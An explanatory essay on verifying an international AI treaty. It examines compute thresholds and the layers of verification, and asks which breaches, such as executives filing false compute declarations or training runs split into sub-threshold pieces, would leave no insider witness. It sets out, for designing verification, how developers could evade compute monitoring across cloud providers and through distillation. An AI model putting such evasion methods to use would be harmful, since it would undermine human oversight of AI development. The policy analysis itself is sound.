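# AI treaty violations that would leave no human insider witness

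## What an AI treaty would require and who could see a breach

An AI treaty would commit states to keeping the development of AI models below limits that each state can check in the others. The simplest limit to write down is on compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. A declaring party, which may be a state or a company that develops AI, files declarations, which are formal statements of what its AI chips did, how much and for whom. A verifier, either a state or an international body, checks compliance. Instruments can do some of the checking, but proposals of this kind also rely on people, because hundreds of employees may know if a developer cheats, and one of them may reveal it.

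That reasoning has a weak point, because some breaches might never be visible to an employee who could recognise them. A handful of executives could agree on a false declaration. A developer could divide a large training run into small declared pieces, so that each team sees only its own. Better algorithms could also produce a much more capable model from honestly declared compute. If such breaches really have no witness, a verifier can't rely on informants and needs another way to find them.

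As of December 2026, no binding international limit on AI training exists. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement (SI, for "super intelligence", is Trump's preferred name for AI).

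### Compute thresholds and declarations

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers first pre-train a model on very large datasets. Any later training, such as fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples, is post-training. Engineers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

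More compute, better algorithms and better data all make models more capable, but compute is the input a treaty can control. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) compare the resources that go into AI and rate only compute as both fairly specialised and physically large. Frontier models need thousands of AI chips, which sit in buildings and draw a lot of power, whereas an algorithm fits on a disk.

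In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of such a treaty, which the United States and China would lead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely, so the limits they propose are strict. They describe the numbers in those limits as guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

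The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Post-training has a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. This limit also covers any further training of models that predate the agreement, because the draft counts that as post-training.

The draft uses the Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, as its yardstick. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in a standard 16-bit number format, so one chip would take about 32 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand would take twelve days at that speed, or a little over three weeks at the half speed that training commonly achieves. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so the draft would ban a new run on the scale of either.

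The draft also limits hardware. A group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, may operate only in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take two years at rated speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and four years at half speed. Scher and colleagues chose this limit so that a forbidden training run outside the monitored facilities would be impractically slow.

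Before any run above 10²² FLOP, the declaring party has to report all training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site then check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, and either approve the run in writing or refuse it. During the run, the verifier can ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intermediate stages. Chips can work with longer or shorter numbers, so under the draft the total is either the raw number of operations or its equivalent in the 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

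Arms control treaties have long used numerical caps. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A nuclear test is one explosion with one yield, whereas measuring a training run requires someone to add up the work many chips do over a long period, under some definition of where one run ends and another begins.

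### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two jobs. The first is to establish that declared work matched its declaration and followed the rules. The second is to establish that no undeclared work took place, either in known data centres or on hidden chips. They identify six largely independent layers of verification that could do both.

One layer consists of security features in the AI chips that could log traces of what each chip has done. Two more are devices outside the chips: network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors, which record things like power use. The other three, which work through people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence activities.

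Baker and colleagues judged that any one of these layers could verify compliance alone if fully built, but in mid-2025 the technical layers were far from complete. The researchers expected that a determined state could get around chip features, taps and sensors until research had made substantial progress, and the strongest taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware next to the chips. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, so a treaty signed at short notice would rely heavily on them.

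The personnel-based layers all rely on the assumption that a large group finds it hard to collude without someone revealing the secret. A whistleblower reveals it on purpose, while an interviewee may reveal it by accident when their story doesn't match a colleague's. An intelligence service can recruit a source without the declaring party's cooperation. It can also break into computers and intercept messages, so this layer does not depend entirely on anyone's willingness to speak.

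The more people who know of a breach, the less likely it is to stay secret. Suppose that each person who knows has the same probability *p* of giving it away, independently of the others. If *n* people know, the chance that nobody gives it away is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, a figure chosen for illustration, five people keep the secret with a probability of 95 per cent, and 287 people with a probability of about 6 per cent. Real people do not act independently, and a state that vets and watches its staff lowers *p* for all of them at once.

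Baker and colleagues counted the named contributors to three well-known models to show how many people large-scale AI development involves. OpenAI named 287 for GPT-4, excluding the Microsoft staff who supplied the infrastructure. Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. Of these, 85, 222 and 712 respectively were core contributors. The companies defined contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out people who could report some kinds of breach, such as data-centre builders and suppliers' staff. The counts also come from models that people built largely by hand, before AI systems began to take over parts of the research.

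There are two reasons to discount these numbers. First, Baker and colleagues write about projects that occupy thousands of chips for several months, but the draft treaty's monitoring starts at 10²² FLOP, which a thousand H100s at half speed can perform in under six hours. Work on that scale may involve very few people, and Baker and colleagues themselves doubt that the personnel-based layers would be robust for small AI deployments. Second, and more seriously, the lists count people who worked on a model, while the *n* in the calculation is the number of people who know that something about the model broke a treaty, which could be far smaller.

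### Who would know of which breach

Baker and colleagues partly address this second number by listing the employees who would have information about each type of violation.

| Violation | Who would have information |
|---|---|
| False declaration of large-scale development or deployment | Researchers and engineers on the declared project; officials and managers who deliberate on, order or coordinate the violation; specialists who defeat the technical checks |
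| Undeclared large-scale use of a known data centre | Researchers and engineers on the undeclared project, or on a lawful project altered to hide it; the same officials and specialists; staff who manage or oversee the chips |
| Large-scale use of undeclared chips | All of the above types except the managers of declared chips; people who design, build, maintain and guard the hidden site; suppliers of chips, energy and equipment; finance, procurement and legal staff |

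The list of possible witnesses is longer for more physical breaches. A hidden data centre, for example, needs electricians and guards, and generates invoices. The row for a false declaration is the shortest because it requires few people and little paperwork.

The list of possible insider witnesses is shorter still, because two of its three groups took part in the violation. The officials ordered or arranged it, and the specialists deceived the verifier's instruments. People in either group might change their minds, and a verifier should make that easy. But an insider witness, strictly speaking, is someone who knows about the violation and did not take part in it, which leaves only the researchers and engineers on the declared project. Baker and colleagues expect that these people could notice a false statement about where a model came from or how it performed in tests. That seems right for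 those who see the statement, but an engineer who never reads what the company told the verifier can't notice that it is false.

### The two things a witness must hold

To witness a breach, then, a person must know both the true fact and the rule or declaration it contradicts. Suppose an engineer knows that a run took 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and a lawyer at the same company files a declaration of 2 × 10²³, a number somebody gave him. If the engineer never sees the declaration and the lawyer never learns the true figure, neither could report a breach, even though neither is hiding anything and together they have all the evidence.

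How hard the second item is to obtain depends on the breach. A flat ban is public, so if the run had taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the engineer would need only to have heard of the treaty. But declarations describe code, data and plans that companies and governments guard closely, and an employee has no routine reason to see those declarations. Baker and colleagues write that employees unaware of any violation may still know something inconsistent with a declaration, and would therefore let staff check the declarations that concern their own work.

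A breach leaves no insider witness when only the people who commit it know both the relevant fact and what that fact contradicts. The clearest example is a false declaration by a few executives. People across the company who ran the chips may know the facts, but only the executives can compare those facts with what they told the verifier.

Compute structuring is the division of a large training run into parts that each stay below a threshold. The total breaks the rule, but each team knows only its own part. Teams may know what the treaty forbids, yet if nobody has added up the parts, no staff member knows of a violation. Presumably somebody planned the division, but the planners are the ones committing the violation. Showing each team the declaration would not obviously help, because each would find its own part described correctly.

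With better algorithms, a developer could declare a training run, carry it out exactly as declared and end up with a far more capable model than the treaty's drafters thought that much compute could produce. Many employees may know every relevant fact, but none of those facts would contradict the declaration. This would be lawful under a treaty that only caps compute. The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research into such algorithms as well as the runs themselves, so the researchers could know they were breaking a rule.

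Whistleblower programmes address a different problem, in which a witness exists but stays silent. People keep quiet out of loyalty, or because they fear losing their jobs or, in some states, much worse. Baker and colleagues suggest that staff regularly visit an office that the verifier has secured, with visits of equal length so that nobody outside can tell who talked. They would also consider asylum and financial rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that their tips help to bring in, awarded about $600 million in 2023.

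They remain unsure whether any of this would overcome a major effort by a state at "compartmentalization and employee loyalty". Loyalty lowers *p*, the chance that a person who knows will speak, though protection and money can raise it again. Compartmentalisation lowers *n*, the number of people who know. If no innocent employee knows of the breach, *n* among them is zero, and the chance that none of them reveals it is (1 − *p*)⁰ = 1, whatever the reward.

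## False declarations decided by a few executives

No international body yet prescribes a form for declaring AI compute. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that each data centre keep a registry of what its chips did. The verifier would check the entries, and the data centre would then have to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). Somebody would have to add up and summarise the entries, then sign the declaration that goes to the verifier. A false figure can enter at any step from the registry to the signed declaration, and how many people know about it depends largely on where it enters.

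### From chip logs to filing

In the earlier example, a run used 8 × 10²³ FLOP but was declared as 2 × 10²³. On a thousand H100s at half speed, the real run would last almost nineteen days and use about 450,000 chip-hours, while a run of the declared size would finish in under five days and use about 112,000. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would permit either size with approval and monitoring. The violation is therefore only the mismatch between the two figures, and someone who sees only the real figure has no cause for alarm.

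Scheduling software logs which chips ran each job and for how long, and the engineers who run the job watch it for all nineteen days. They know the true figure better than anyone, but they don't see the filed figure, which another department writes, perhaps weeks earlier or later.

Staff in finance or capacity planning add up the logs into monthly internal totals, which the company uses to pay for electricity and decide how many chips to buy. These totals are normally accurate, because false ones would lead the company to plan badly. The people who compile them know that 450,000 chip-hours were used, though perhaps not for which model, and like the engineers, they have little reason to read the declaration.

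A lawyer or compliance officer then drafts the summary, and one or more executives sign it. At this step, the filed figure can differ from the one in the logs. If an executive gives the drafter a false figure of 2 × 10²³, the drafter records it in good faith without opening the logs. After the company files the summary, the verifier's analysts read it, and officials in a ministry that passes it on may also read it, but all of them know only the filed figure.

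At least for this kind of lie, the breach therefore has no insider witness, because only the executives who replaced the true figure with the false one know both. Hundreds of people may know the true figure, and a dozen or more may know the false one.

### The chance that one of the authors talks

The only people left who could report the false declaration are the executives who made it. If people act independently, the chance of at least one report within a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is here each person's chance of reporting in that year. With an illustrative *p* of 0.5 per cent, the chance that at least one of five executives reports is about 2.5 per cent. If all 287 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-4 knew, it would be about 76 per cent. Five executives would each need a 25 per cent chance of confessing every year to match that.

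Nobody knows *p*, so these percentages are useful only for comparing groups of different sizes. Assuming independence also overstates the large group's chance of producing a report. Suppose it is equally likely that fear silences everybody or that each person has a 1 per cent chance of speaking. The average is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance of a report from 287 people drops from 76 to 47 per cent, because the size of the group makes no difference when everybody is silent. The chance for the five executives stays at about 2.5 per cent. Dependence between people therefore narrows the gap between large and small groups but leaves most of it in place.

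Giving the executives the same *p* as everyone else is harder to defend, because they chose the lie or were chosen to carry it out, and reporting it would mean confessing to their own offence. A state that vets and watches them could push *p* far below 0.5 per cent. But *p* could also be higher than these reasons suggest if one of the five loses a power struggle or wants to be the first to cooperate with an investigation.

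### An attempt to measure *p*

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate *p* from real secrets. He wanted to know whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could have lasted as long as believers suppose. In his model leaks occur at random at an average rate φ, so the chance that a secret has come out after *t* years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^N

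and N is the number of conspirators. (Since φ can never exceed 1, a secret shared by a million people would still have at least a 37 per cent chance of surviving its first year. For small groups this oddity makes no difference, and the result is almost the same as with the simpler formula.)

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out, assuming that each had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was. The US National Security Agency ran its PRISM surveillance programme for about six years before Edward Snowden exposed it. An even chance over six years means roughly 0.12 leaks a year, which, divided among 30,000 people, is about 4 in a million per person a year. The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from African American men with syphilis, involved 6,700 people over 25 years and gave almost the same figure. A scandal over unsound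 forensic work at the FBI, with 500 people over six years, gave 245 in a million.

Grimes wanted to give the conspirators every advantage, so he used the lowest of these values. The table applies the simple formula to his range.

| Chance that each person reveals the secret in a year | 5 people | 287 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent (illustrative) | 2.5% | 76% |
| 245 in a million (Grimes's highest estimate) | 0.12% | 6.8% |
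| About 4 in a million (Grimes's lowest estimate) | 0.002% | 0.12% |

At the lowest estimated leak rate, even a group of 287 people would almost never leak within a year. Grimes calculates that 125 people could keep a secret for a century with a risk of exposure of no more than 5 per cent. If that rate were correct, whistleblower programmes would be almost useless against any breach of this kind, large or small, so it matters a good deal whether the estimate is sound.

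One error in Grimes's paper does not affect his estimates of *p*. In cases where conspirators die off, his equations made the total probability of exposure rise for some decades and then fall. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that a secret which has come out cannot become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the equations with a version that adds up the risk over time, so the probability can only rise. The old and new versions agree when the number of conspirators stays constant.

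The headcounts are a worse problem. The 30,000 for PRISM is the agency's entire staff, and Robbins thinks only hundreds or even tens of people may have been involved. If 300 people knew, the same equation gives a *p* a hundred times higher. Grimes acknowledges that he overcounted on purpose to keep *p* low. But Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that the sample biases *p* upward, because it contains only secrets that came out and nobody can count the ones that were kept. Grimes thinks his high headcounts outweigh this bias. He may be right, but he has no way to show it, so 4 in a million isn't reliable as either an estimate or a minimum.

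The most telling objection for false declarations is that no conspirator gave the secret away in any of the three cases, a point Hagen takes from the philosopher M Dentith. Snowden was outside the group that devised the surveillance programmes he came across. Frederic Whitehurst reported fraud in the FBI's laboratory that he had taken no part in. Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service, and went to the press when his superiors ignored him. Hagen adds that all three were nevertheless insiders of the institutions concerned. Swapping a figure in a signed summary does not produce insider witnesses like them.

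Grimes's data therefore include no case in which one of a few people who devised a secret plan confessed and, as Robbins notes, no secret held by only ten or twenty people. No one has measured *p* for an executive who helped to falsify a declaration. Grimes suspects that secrets last mainly because few people hold them, and less because each holder is unusually discreet, and the arithmetic suggests the same.

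### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Corporate fraud offers a larger sample and a closer analogy, since it often consists of a false statement that a few managers prepare for outsiders. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and discarded the small, foreign, dismissed and frivolous ones, which left 216 cases of alleged fraud between 1996 and 2004. Nearly all of these ended in a settlement without an admission of guilt.

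For each case, the researchers searched for news coverage, found about 800 articles, and used them to work out who first started the exposure. Being famous as a whistleblower was not enough to get the credit. They credit the exposure of Enron, for instance, to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* and not to Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

In roughly a third of cases, the company's own management or board disclosed the matter. Of the 152 cases that outsiders or individual employees revealed, employees revealed 17 per cent, or about 26, and no other group revealed more. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, revealed 14.5 per cent, the media and industry regulators 13 per cent each, auditors 10.5 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 per cent. Dyck and colleagues warn that employees may have secretly tipped off some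 of the others, which would make 17 per cent too low.

Even so, the number should worry a verifier. These were large companies in an open society with a free press, and the sample includes only frauds that someone eventually discovered. If small groups keep secrets better, the sample probably underrepresents their frauds.

Financial rewards clearly encouraged employees to reveal fraud. American law lets people who report fraud against the government collect 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. These rewards are available especially often in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the healthcare frauds and 14 per cent of those in other industries. Legal protection seems to have done much less. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the safeguards Congress gave whistleblowers after Enron had any effect. In 82 per cent of the cases with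 a named employee, that person alleged that they were fired, pressured to resign or given seriously different duties because they revealed the fraud.

Later research puts more weight on conscience. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports that the whistleblower appeared to have acted partly from moral motives in at least 87 per cent of its cases. Scher and colleagues similarly hope that people who take part in a secret violation of their treaty will report it, because they may themselves fear what superintelligence would do. This is plausible for an engineer ordered to join a clandestine project, but less so for the executives who gave the order. They have presumably already weighed the danger and gone ahead, though one of them could still reconsider.

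### How far the evidence carries over to states

How much of this applies depends on whether a company is cheating with its government's backing. A developer that deceives its own government as well as the verifier is in much the same position as the companies in the sample. Its employees can go to a domestic regulator, a court or a newspaper, and its executives can bargain for leniency. According to Dyck and colleagues, many of the employees in the sample cared more about escaping liability for their own part in the fraud than about a reward.

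That incentive reverses when a state is behind the lie. An informant would need to satisfy a prosecutor who works for the government that wants the secret kept, and would probably have to leave the country to spend a foreign reward. The state can also punish disclosure as treason. States have filed false declarations before, as Iraq and North Korea did about nuclear material.

Most of the other people who expose wrongdoing would also be unable to reveal a false declaration. People other than employees made 83 per cent of the 152 revelations, and many of them relied on published accounts, market prices or legal powers that they held for another purpose. Short sellers have nothing to trade on when a compute declaration is confidential, and reporters in some countries could not print the story even if they had it.

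Industry regulators are the closest parallel to a treaty verifier. Some uncovered securities fraud while using their powers to demand documents on other matters. They didn't need a willing informant, but they did need access to more than the company's own summary. Dyck and colleagues quote the head of a large accounting firm on the limits of auditors, who check statements "based on information that the company itself provides". A verifier that reads only the signed summary has the same limit and lacks the auditors' familiarity with the company's books.

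### When the lie needs more people

The claim that there is no witness holds only if the executives can change one number near the end of the process and leave the underlying records alone. If the verifier can also ask for the registry of chip activity, someone has to alter the logs to match the false summary. Executives seldom have the technical access or skill to do that, so they would need engineers and administrators, each of whom would learn both the true figure and the false one. If twenty such people join the original five, the chance of a report within a year rises from 2.5 to about 12 per cent at a *p* of 0.5 per cent. Any of the twenty who refuses to help is also an insider witness in the full sense.

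Contact between staff and the verifier has a similar effect. If an inspector asks an engineer how long the run took, the engineer will truthfully say nineteen days unless someone has coached them to say five. That coaching reveals that there is something to hide, and everyone who worked on the run may need it. Rules that let staff see the parts of a declaration about their own work would have much the same effect without any interviews.

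The risk of exposure also grows with time. A treaty would presumably require declarations for each large run or at regular intervals, so a false figure in one declaration would have to be consistent with the figures in the next. If five people keep the secret for ten years, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 22 per cent, at a *p* of 0.5 per cent a year. If each of the five posts changes hands every four years, fifteen people will have known by the end of the decade, including those who have left, and the chance rises to about 36 per cent. It may be higher still, because former executives no longer have a position to protect.

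Unlike the person who devised the lie, a new chief executive who reads the old files and sees two figures for the same run has done nothing wrong yet. Until she signs a false declaration of her own, she is an insider witness who can blame her predecessor. This seems to happen in companies. In the sample studied by Dyck and colleagues, the great majority of cases in which a firm revealed its own fraud coincided with a change of management or a financial crisis that forced a restructuring.

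None of these pressures is certain to arise. A government can choose successors who already know the declaration is false, or keep the same people in their posts for decades. A developer that lies once, about a single run, does not need to alter records or brief staff if the verifier never asks for the logs.

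## Large training runs divided into small declared pieces

A developer can build a forbidden model while declaring only accurate figures. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits each training run to 10²⁴ FLOP. If a developer declares eleven runs of 9 × 10²³ FLOP each, every run is under the limit, but together they use 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times the limit. Putting all of that compute into one model would produce what the limit was meant to prevent.

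### Pieces side by side and pieces in sequence

A developer can divide a run by training several copies of a model at the same time on different parts of the data and combining what they learn. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes this form of compute structuring, with the pieces running in parallel at different cloud providers. A developer can also train in stages, starting each run from the model the last one produced.

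Both methods have innocent uses. According to Kryś and colleagues, Google and OpenAI have already trained single models across several data centres, and a shortage of power at any one site gives developers a reason to do so. Developers also routinely train in stages, since fine-tuning always starts from an earlier model. A verifier therefore can't treat a divided training run as evidence of cheating.

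The draft treaty restricts successive training stages more tightly than parallel copies. Every stage after the first falls under the lower limit for post-training, so the example of eleven pieces works only if the pieces train side by side on separate copies. A developer training a single model in stages would need about ninety further runs after the first piece to reach the same total, and inspectors, who would have to approve each run, would presumably start to ask questions.

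### What each team sees

Each piece would take a thousand H100s about three weeks at half speed, or roughly half a million chip-hours. The team in charge follows a plan that inspectors have approved, and the declaration describes the team's work correctly. Capacity planners can see that the company used 5.6 million chip-hours on all eleven jobs, but a large developer runs many jobs, and only whoever planned the series knows which of them went into the same model.

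This account leaves out the work of joining the pieces. The engineers who write and run the software that combines the copies will know that the pieces belong together. If the training is split into successive stages, a team that receives a partly trained model will know that other runs came before its own, though perhaps not how large they were. So the claim that there is no witness holds only if the planners join the pieces themselves, or if software does it and nobody else looks closely.

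An engineer who worked out the total would also need to know that the limit applied to it. The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. A verifier could argue that eleven copies which exchange results form one process, and the developer could answer that each copy is a separate run. The article that sets the training limits applies them to each run and gives no rule for adding runs together. The draft's article on hardware does forbid parties to break up groups of chips to escape monitoring. A similar ban on splitting training runs to escape the limits would give the engineer a definite violation to report.

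### How existing rules add up compute

Two laws already have counting rules that go further. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. A company therefore can't stay below the limit by counting each training stage separately.

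Earlier American texts were looser. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted under Executive Order 14110, the federal reporting rule in force from 2023 to January 2025. SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed, set a separate limit of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for fine-tuning an already covered model, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

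SB 53 is less clear when several companies work on one model. The statute defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to cross the limit (Counsel Stack). If two companies each used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the same model, the model would be over the limit, but on a literal reading neither company would be a frontier developer. Most of the law's requirements apply only to companies with revenues above $500 million (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

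The European Union has the most detailed rule. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what to count. The guidelines don't bind developers, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the Act. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. A developer that merges several models adds up the compute behind each one. It also counts the compute it spent generating private synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100.

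The table applies the three texts to the same cases. For the draft treaty, it covers only the article that sets the training limits.

| Compute spent on | Draft treaty | SB 53 | European guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later training by the same developer | Separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for each run | Counts | Counts |
| Separate models that the developer merges | No rule | Not named | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | No rule | Not named | Counts |
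| Later training by another developer | Separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for each run | Counts, but may leave no developer responsible | Makes the other developer responsible if it exceeds a third of the original compute |
| A larger model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate | No rule | Not named | Does not count |

The one-third rule in the European column applies to companies that modify somebody else's model. If five companies each added 30 per cent of the original compute, they would together add 1.5 times the original compute, and none of them would meet the criterion. A single small addition can also matter. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), an article by lawyers in Technology's Legal Edge, reports cases in which fine-tuning with far less than a third of the original compute quickly changed what a model could do.

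Pistillo and Villalobos would set a lower threshold, counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute. They chose that figure because fine-tuning with 14.4 per cent of the original compute produced a statistically significant performance improvement of about 2 per cent. But any rule that ignores small additions has to specify whether several of them count together. Otherwise, a developer could still divide a large run into pieces that are each too small to count.

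The last row of the table concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a new model (the student) to imitate the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The Commission leaves the teacher's training compute out of the student's total. A developer that already owns a powerful model could therefore pass on some of its abilities to a new model while declaring little compute. Counting all of the teacher's compute would be too strict, since it would put every student of a very large model over the limit, however weak the student was.

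Pistillo and Villalobos propose a middle course of assuming that reusing a model in this way reduces the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. A student trained with 9 × 10²³ FLOP might then count as 9 × 10²⁴. They admit that their estimates of such savings come from experiments designed for other purposes, so a treaty could not safely copy the number.

Measurement error limits how precisely any of these rules can be enforced. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent. Under a treaty with the same tolerance, a run declared at 9 × 10²³ FLOP might have used 1.17 × 10²⁴, and the developer would have broken the limit with a single piece.

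### A record of each model's ancestors

A verifier can add up the runs behind a model only if it knows which runs those were. For every declared model, it would need a record of the earlier models that supplied its starting parameters, the compute that each run used and the developer that carried it out. The record would also have to name any models that generated its training data or served as teachers. The total for a model *M* is then

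C(*M*) = Σ c(*r*), over every distinct run *r* that contributed to *M*,

where c(*r*) is the compute that run used. The word "distinct" prevents double counting. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10²³ FLOP on a base model, trains two copies of it for another 2 × 10²³ each, and merges them. Each copy has a cumulative total of 7 × 10²³, and adding those two totals gives 1.4 × 10²⁴, which would break a 10²⁴ limit. But both totals include the base model. The developer really spent 9 × 10²³, which is within the limit, and would need the record to prove it.

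Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the verifier would already have access to most of the evidence it needs, including the code, compute estimates and checkpoints of monitored runs. The code should show whether a run starts from random values or from a saved model. If it starts from a saved model, the verifier could compare that model with the final checkpoints of earlier declared runs, and a match would reveal a link the developer had left out. Somebody would have to keep all these files together and search them, because an inspector who approves one run at a time has no more reason than the engineers to notice that the runs form a series.

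Some ancestors would still be missing, because runs below 10²² FLOP go unreported and many models descend from openly released ones whose makers never published their compute. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, under the Commission's approach, a company that can't estimate the original compute of a model with systemic risk compares its own compute with a third of 10²⁵ FLOP instead. A treaty could likewise assign a default value to any ancestor whose compute is unknown.

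An ancestry record would also produce witnesses. If each declaration has to include the name of the model that a run started from, a developer that hides a link must file a false declaration, and the engineers who loaded the starting model could recognise the false entry if they saw it. With an illustrative *p* of 0.5 per cent a year, the probability that a breach known only to three planners would be revealed within a year is 1.5 per cent. If eleven teams of ten people could each recognise a false entry about their own run, the probability would be about 42 per cent.

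Oversight of training runs starts with what developers report about themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found no independent technical means of verifying the compute that developers report.

### The comparison with structured deposits

Some bank customers have long split large cash deposits so that no single payment is big enough to report. Financial regulators call this structuring, and AI policy researchers borrowed the term. Anti-money-laundering rules treat linked deposits as one. The bank can add up the payments under the customer's name, so the clerk who accepts a small deposit does not need to suspect anything.

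*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) says a single cloud provider should be able to detect a run spread across its own data centres fairly easily, since it holds the records for all of them. Ansari describes a proposal under which providers would count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to about 560,000 chip-hours on H100s running at half their peak speed. A customer who ran all eleven pieces with one provider would use ten times that many.

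If eleven providers each hosted one piece, none of them would see a customer exceed the limit. A warning set at half the limit would go off at all of them, but also for many legitimate customers. To find the total, the providers would have to pool their records, as banks do when they report to an authority that can combine their information. They would also have to recognise the same customer behind different company names, which means checking who owns and runs each company. Ansari considers such checks straightforward for one provider but difficult to coordinate across several. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues thought work on customer checks and monitoring chip activity was moving too slowly to contain the risk.

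Pooled records are useful only if each provider can tell training apart from other work on its own chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) identifies this dependence as a weak point. Ansari reports that software has recognised training with 95 per cent accuracy when customers did not try to hide it, but knows of no systematic test against customers who did.

The analogy is limited in a way that matters for the counting rule, because deposits add up whatever the customer does with the money, while runs add up only if they contribute to the same model. A company that trained eleven unrelated models of 9 × 10²³ FLOP each would show the same customer total as the cheat but would have broken no rule. A high total can therefore justify questions, but the verifier would need the ancestry record to answer them. A treaty verifier would have one advantage over a bank,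 because under the draft it would receive the declarations for all eleven pieces, wherever the developer ran them, and could compare them without asking anyone to share information.

### When division creates witnesses

Spreading a run over many places can also make it harder to keep secret. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) uses a simulation to show that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing compute threshold using sites too small to require registration, though a 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost about three times as much as at a single site. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the estimates for larger runs are extrapolations, and Rahman considers them much less certain above 10²⁶ FLOP.

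These sites would be undeclared, unlike the eleven pieces, but the argument about staff applies to both. Buying, installing and maintaining equipment in many places takes far more people than doing so in one data centre. Rahman counts each of them as someone who might report the violation, and considers whistleblower programmes well suited to detecting this kind of evasion.

That count is probably too generous. A technician who installs chips at one small site sees something that looks legal, and so lacks half of what a witness needs. The draft treaty helps a little, because it treats chips that work together over a network as one group, wherever they are. A technician who knew the site was working with others would know the developer should have declared it. People who travel between sites, order the equipment or manage the connections are more likely to know that the sites work together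 than someone who works at only one.

Rahman rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes against this kind of evasion as high for companies and other non-state actors but low for states, because a programme run by one country can't easily reach people who work on another government's project. He rates a chip registry that also verifies location as high for non-state actors and medium for states. He rates short-notice inspections and a limit on the memory of unregistered groups of chips as medium for both. The memory limit would force an evader to use more sites and therefore more people, and the draft by Scher and colleagues includes one.

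Pieces that run inside one declared data centre don't need these extra people. The usual staff look after the chips while software starts each job, stores the result and passes it on. Nobody needs to rent a building or explain a purchase, and Rahman notes that a small team in a single secure facility could in principle run the whole operation. This case is harder for a whistleblower programme, even though the verifier knows where every chip is. The verifier can measure the chips' total work, but still has to find out how much of it went into the same model.

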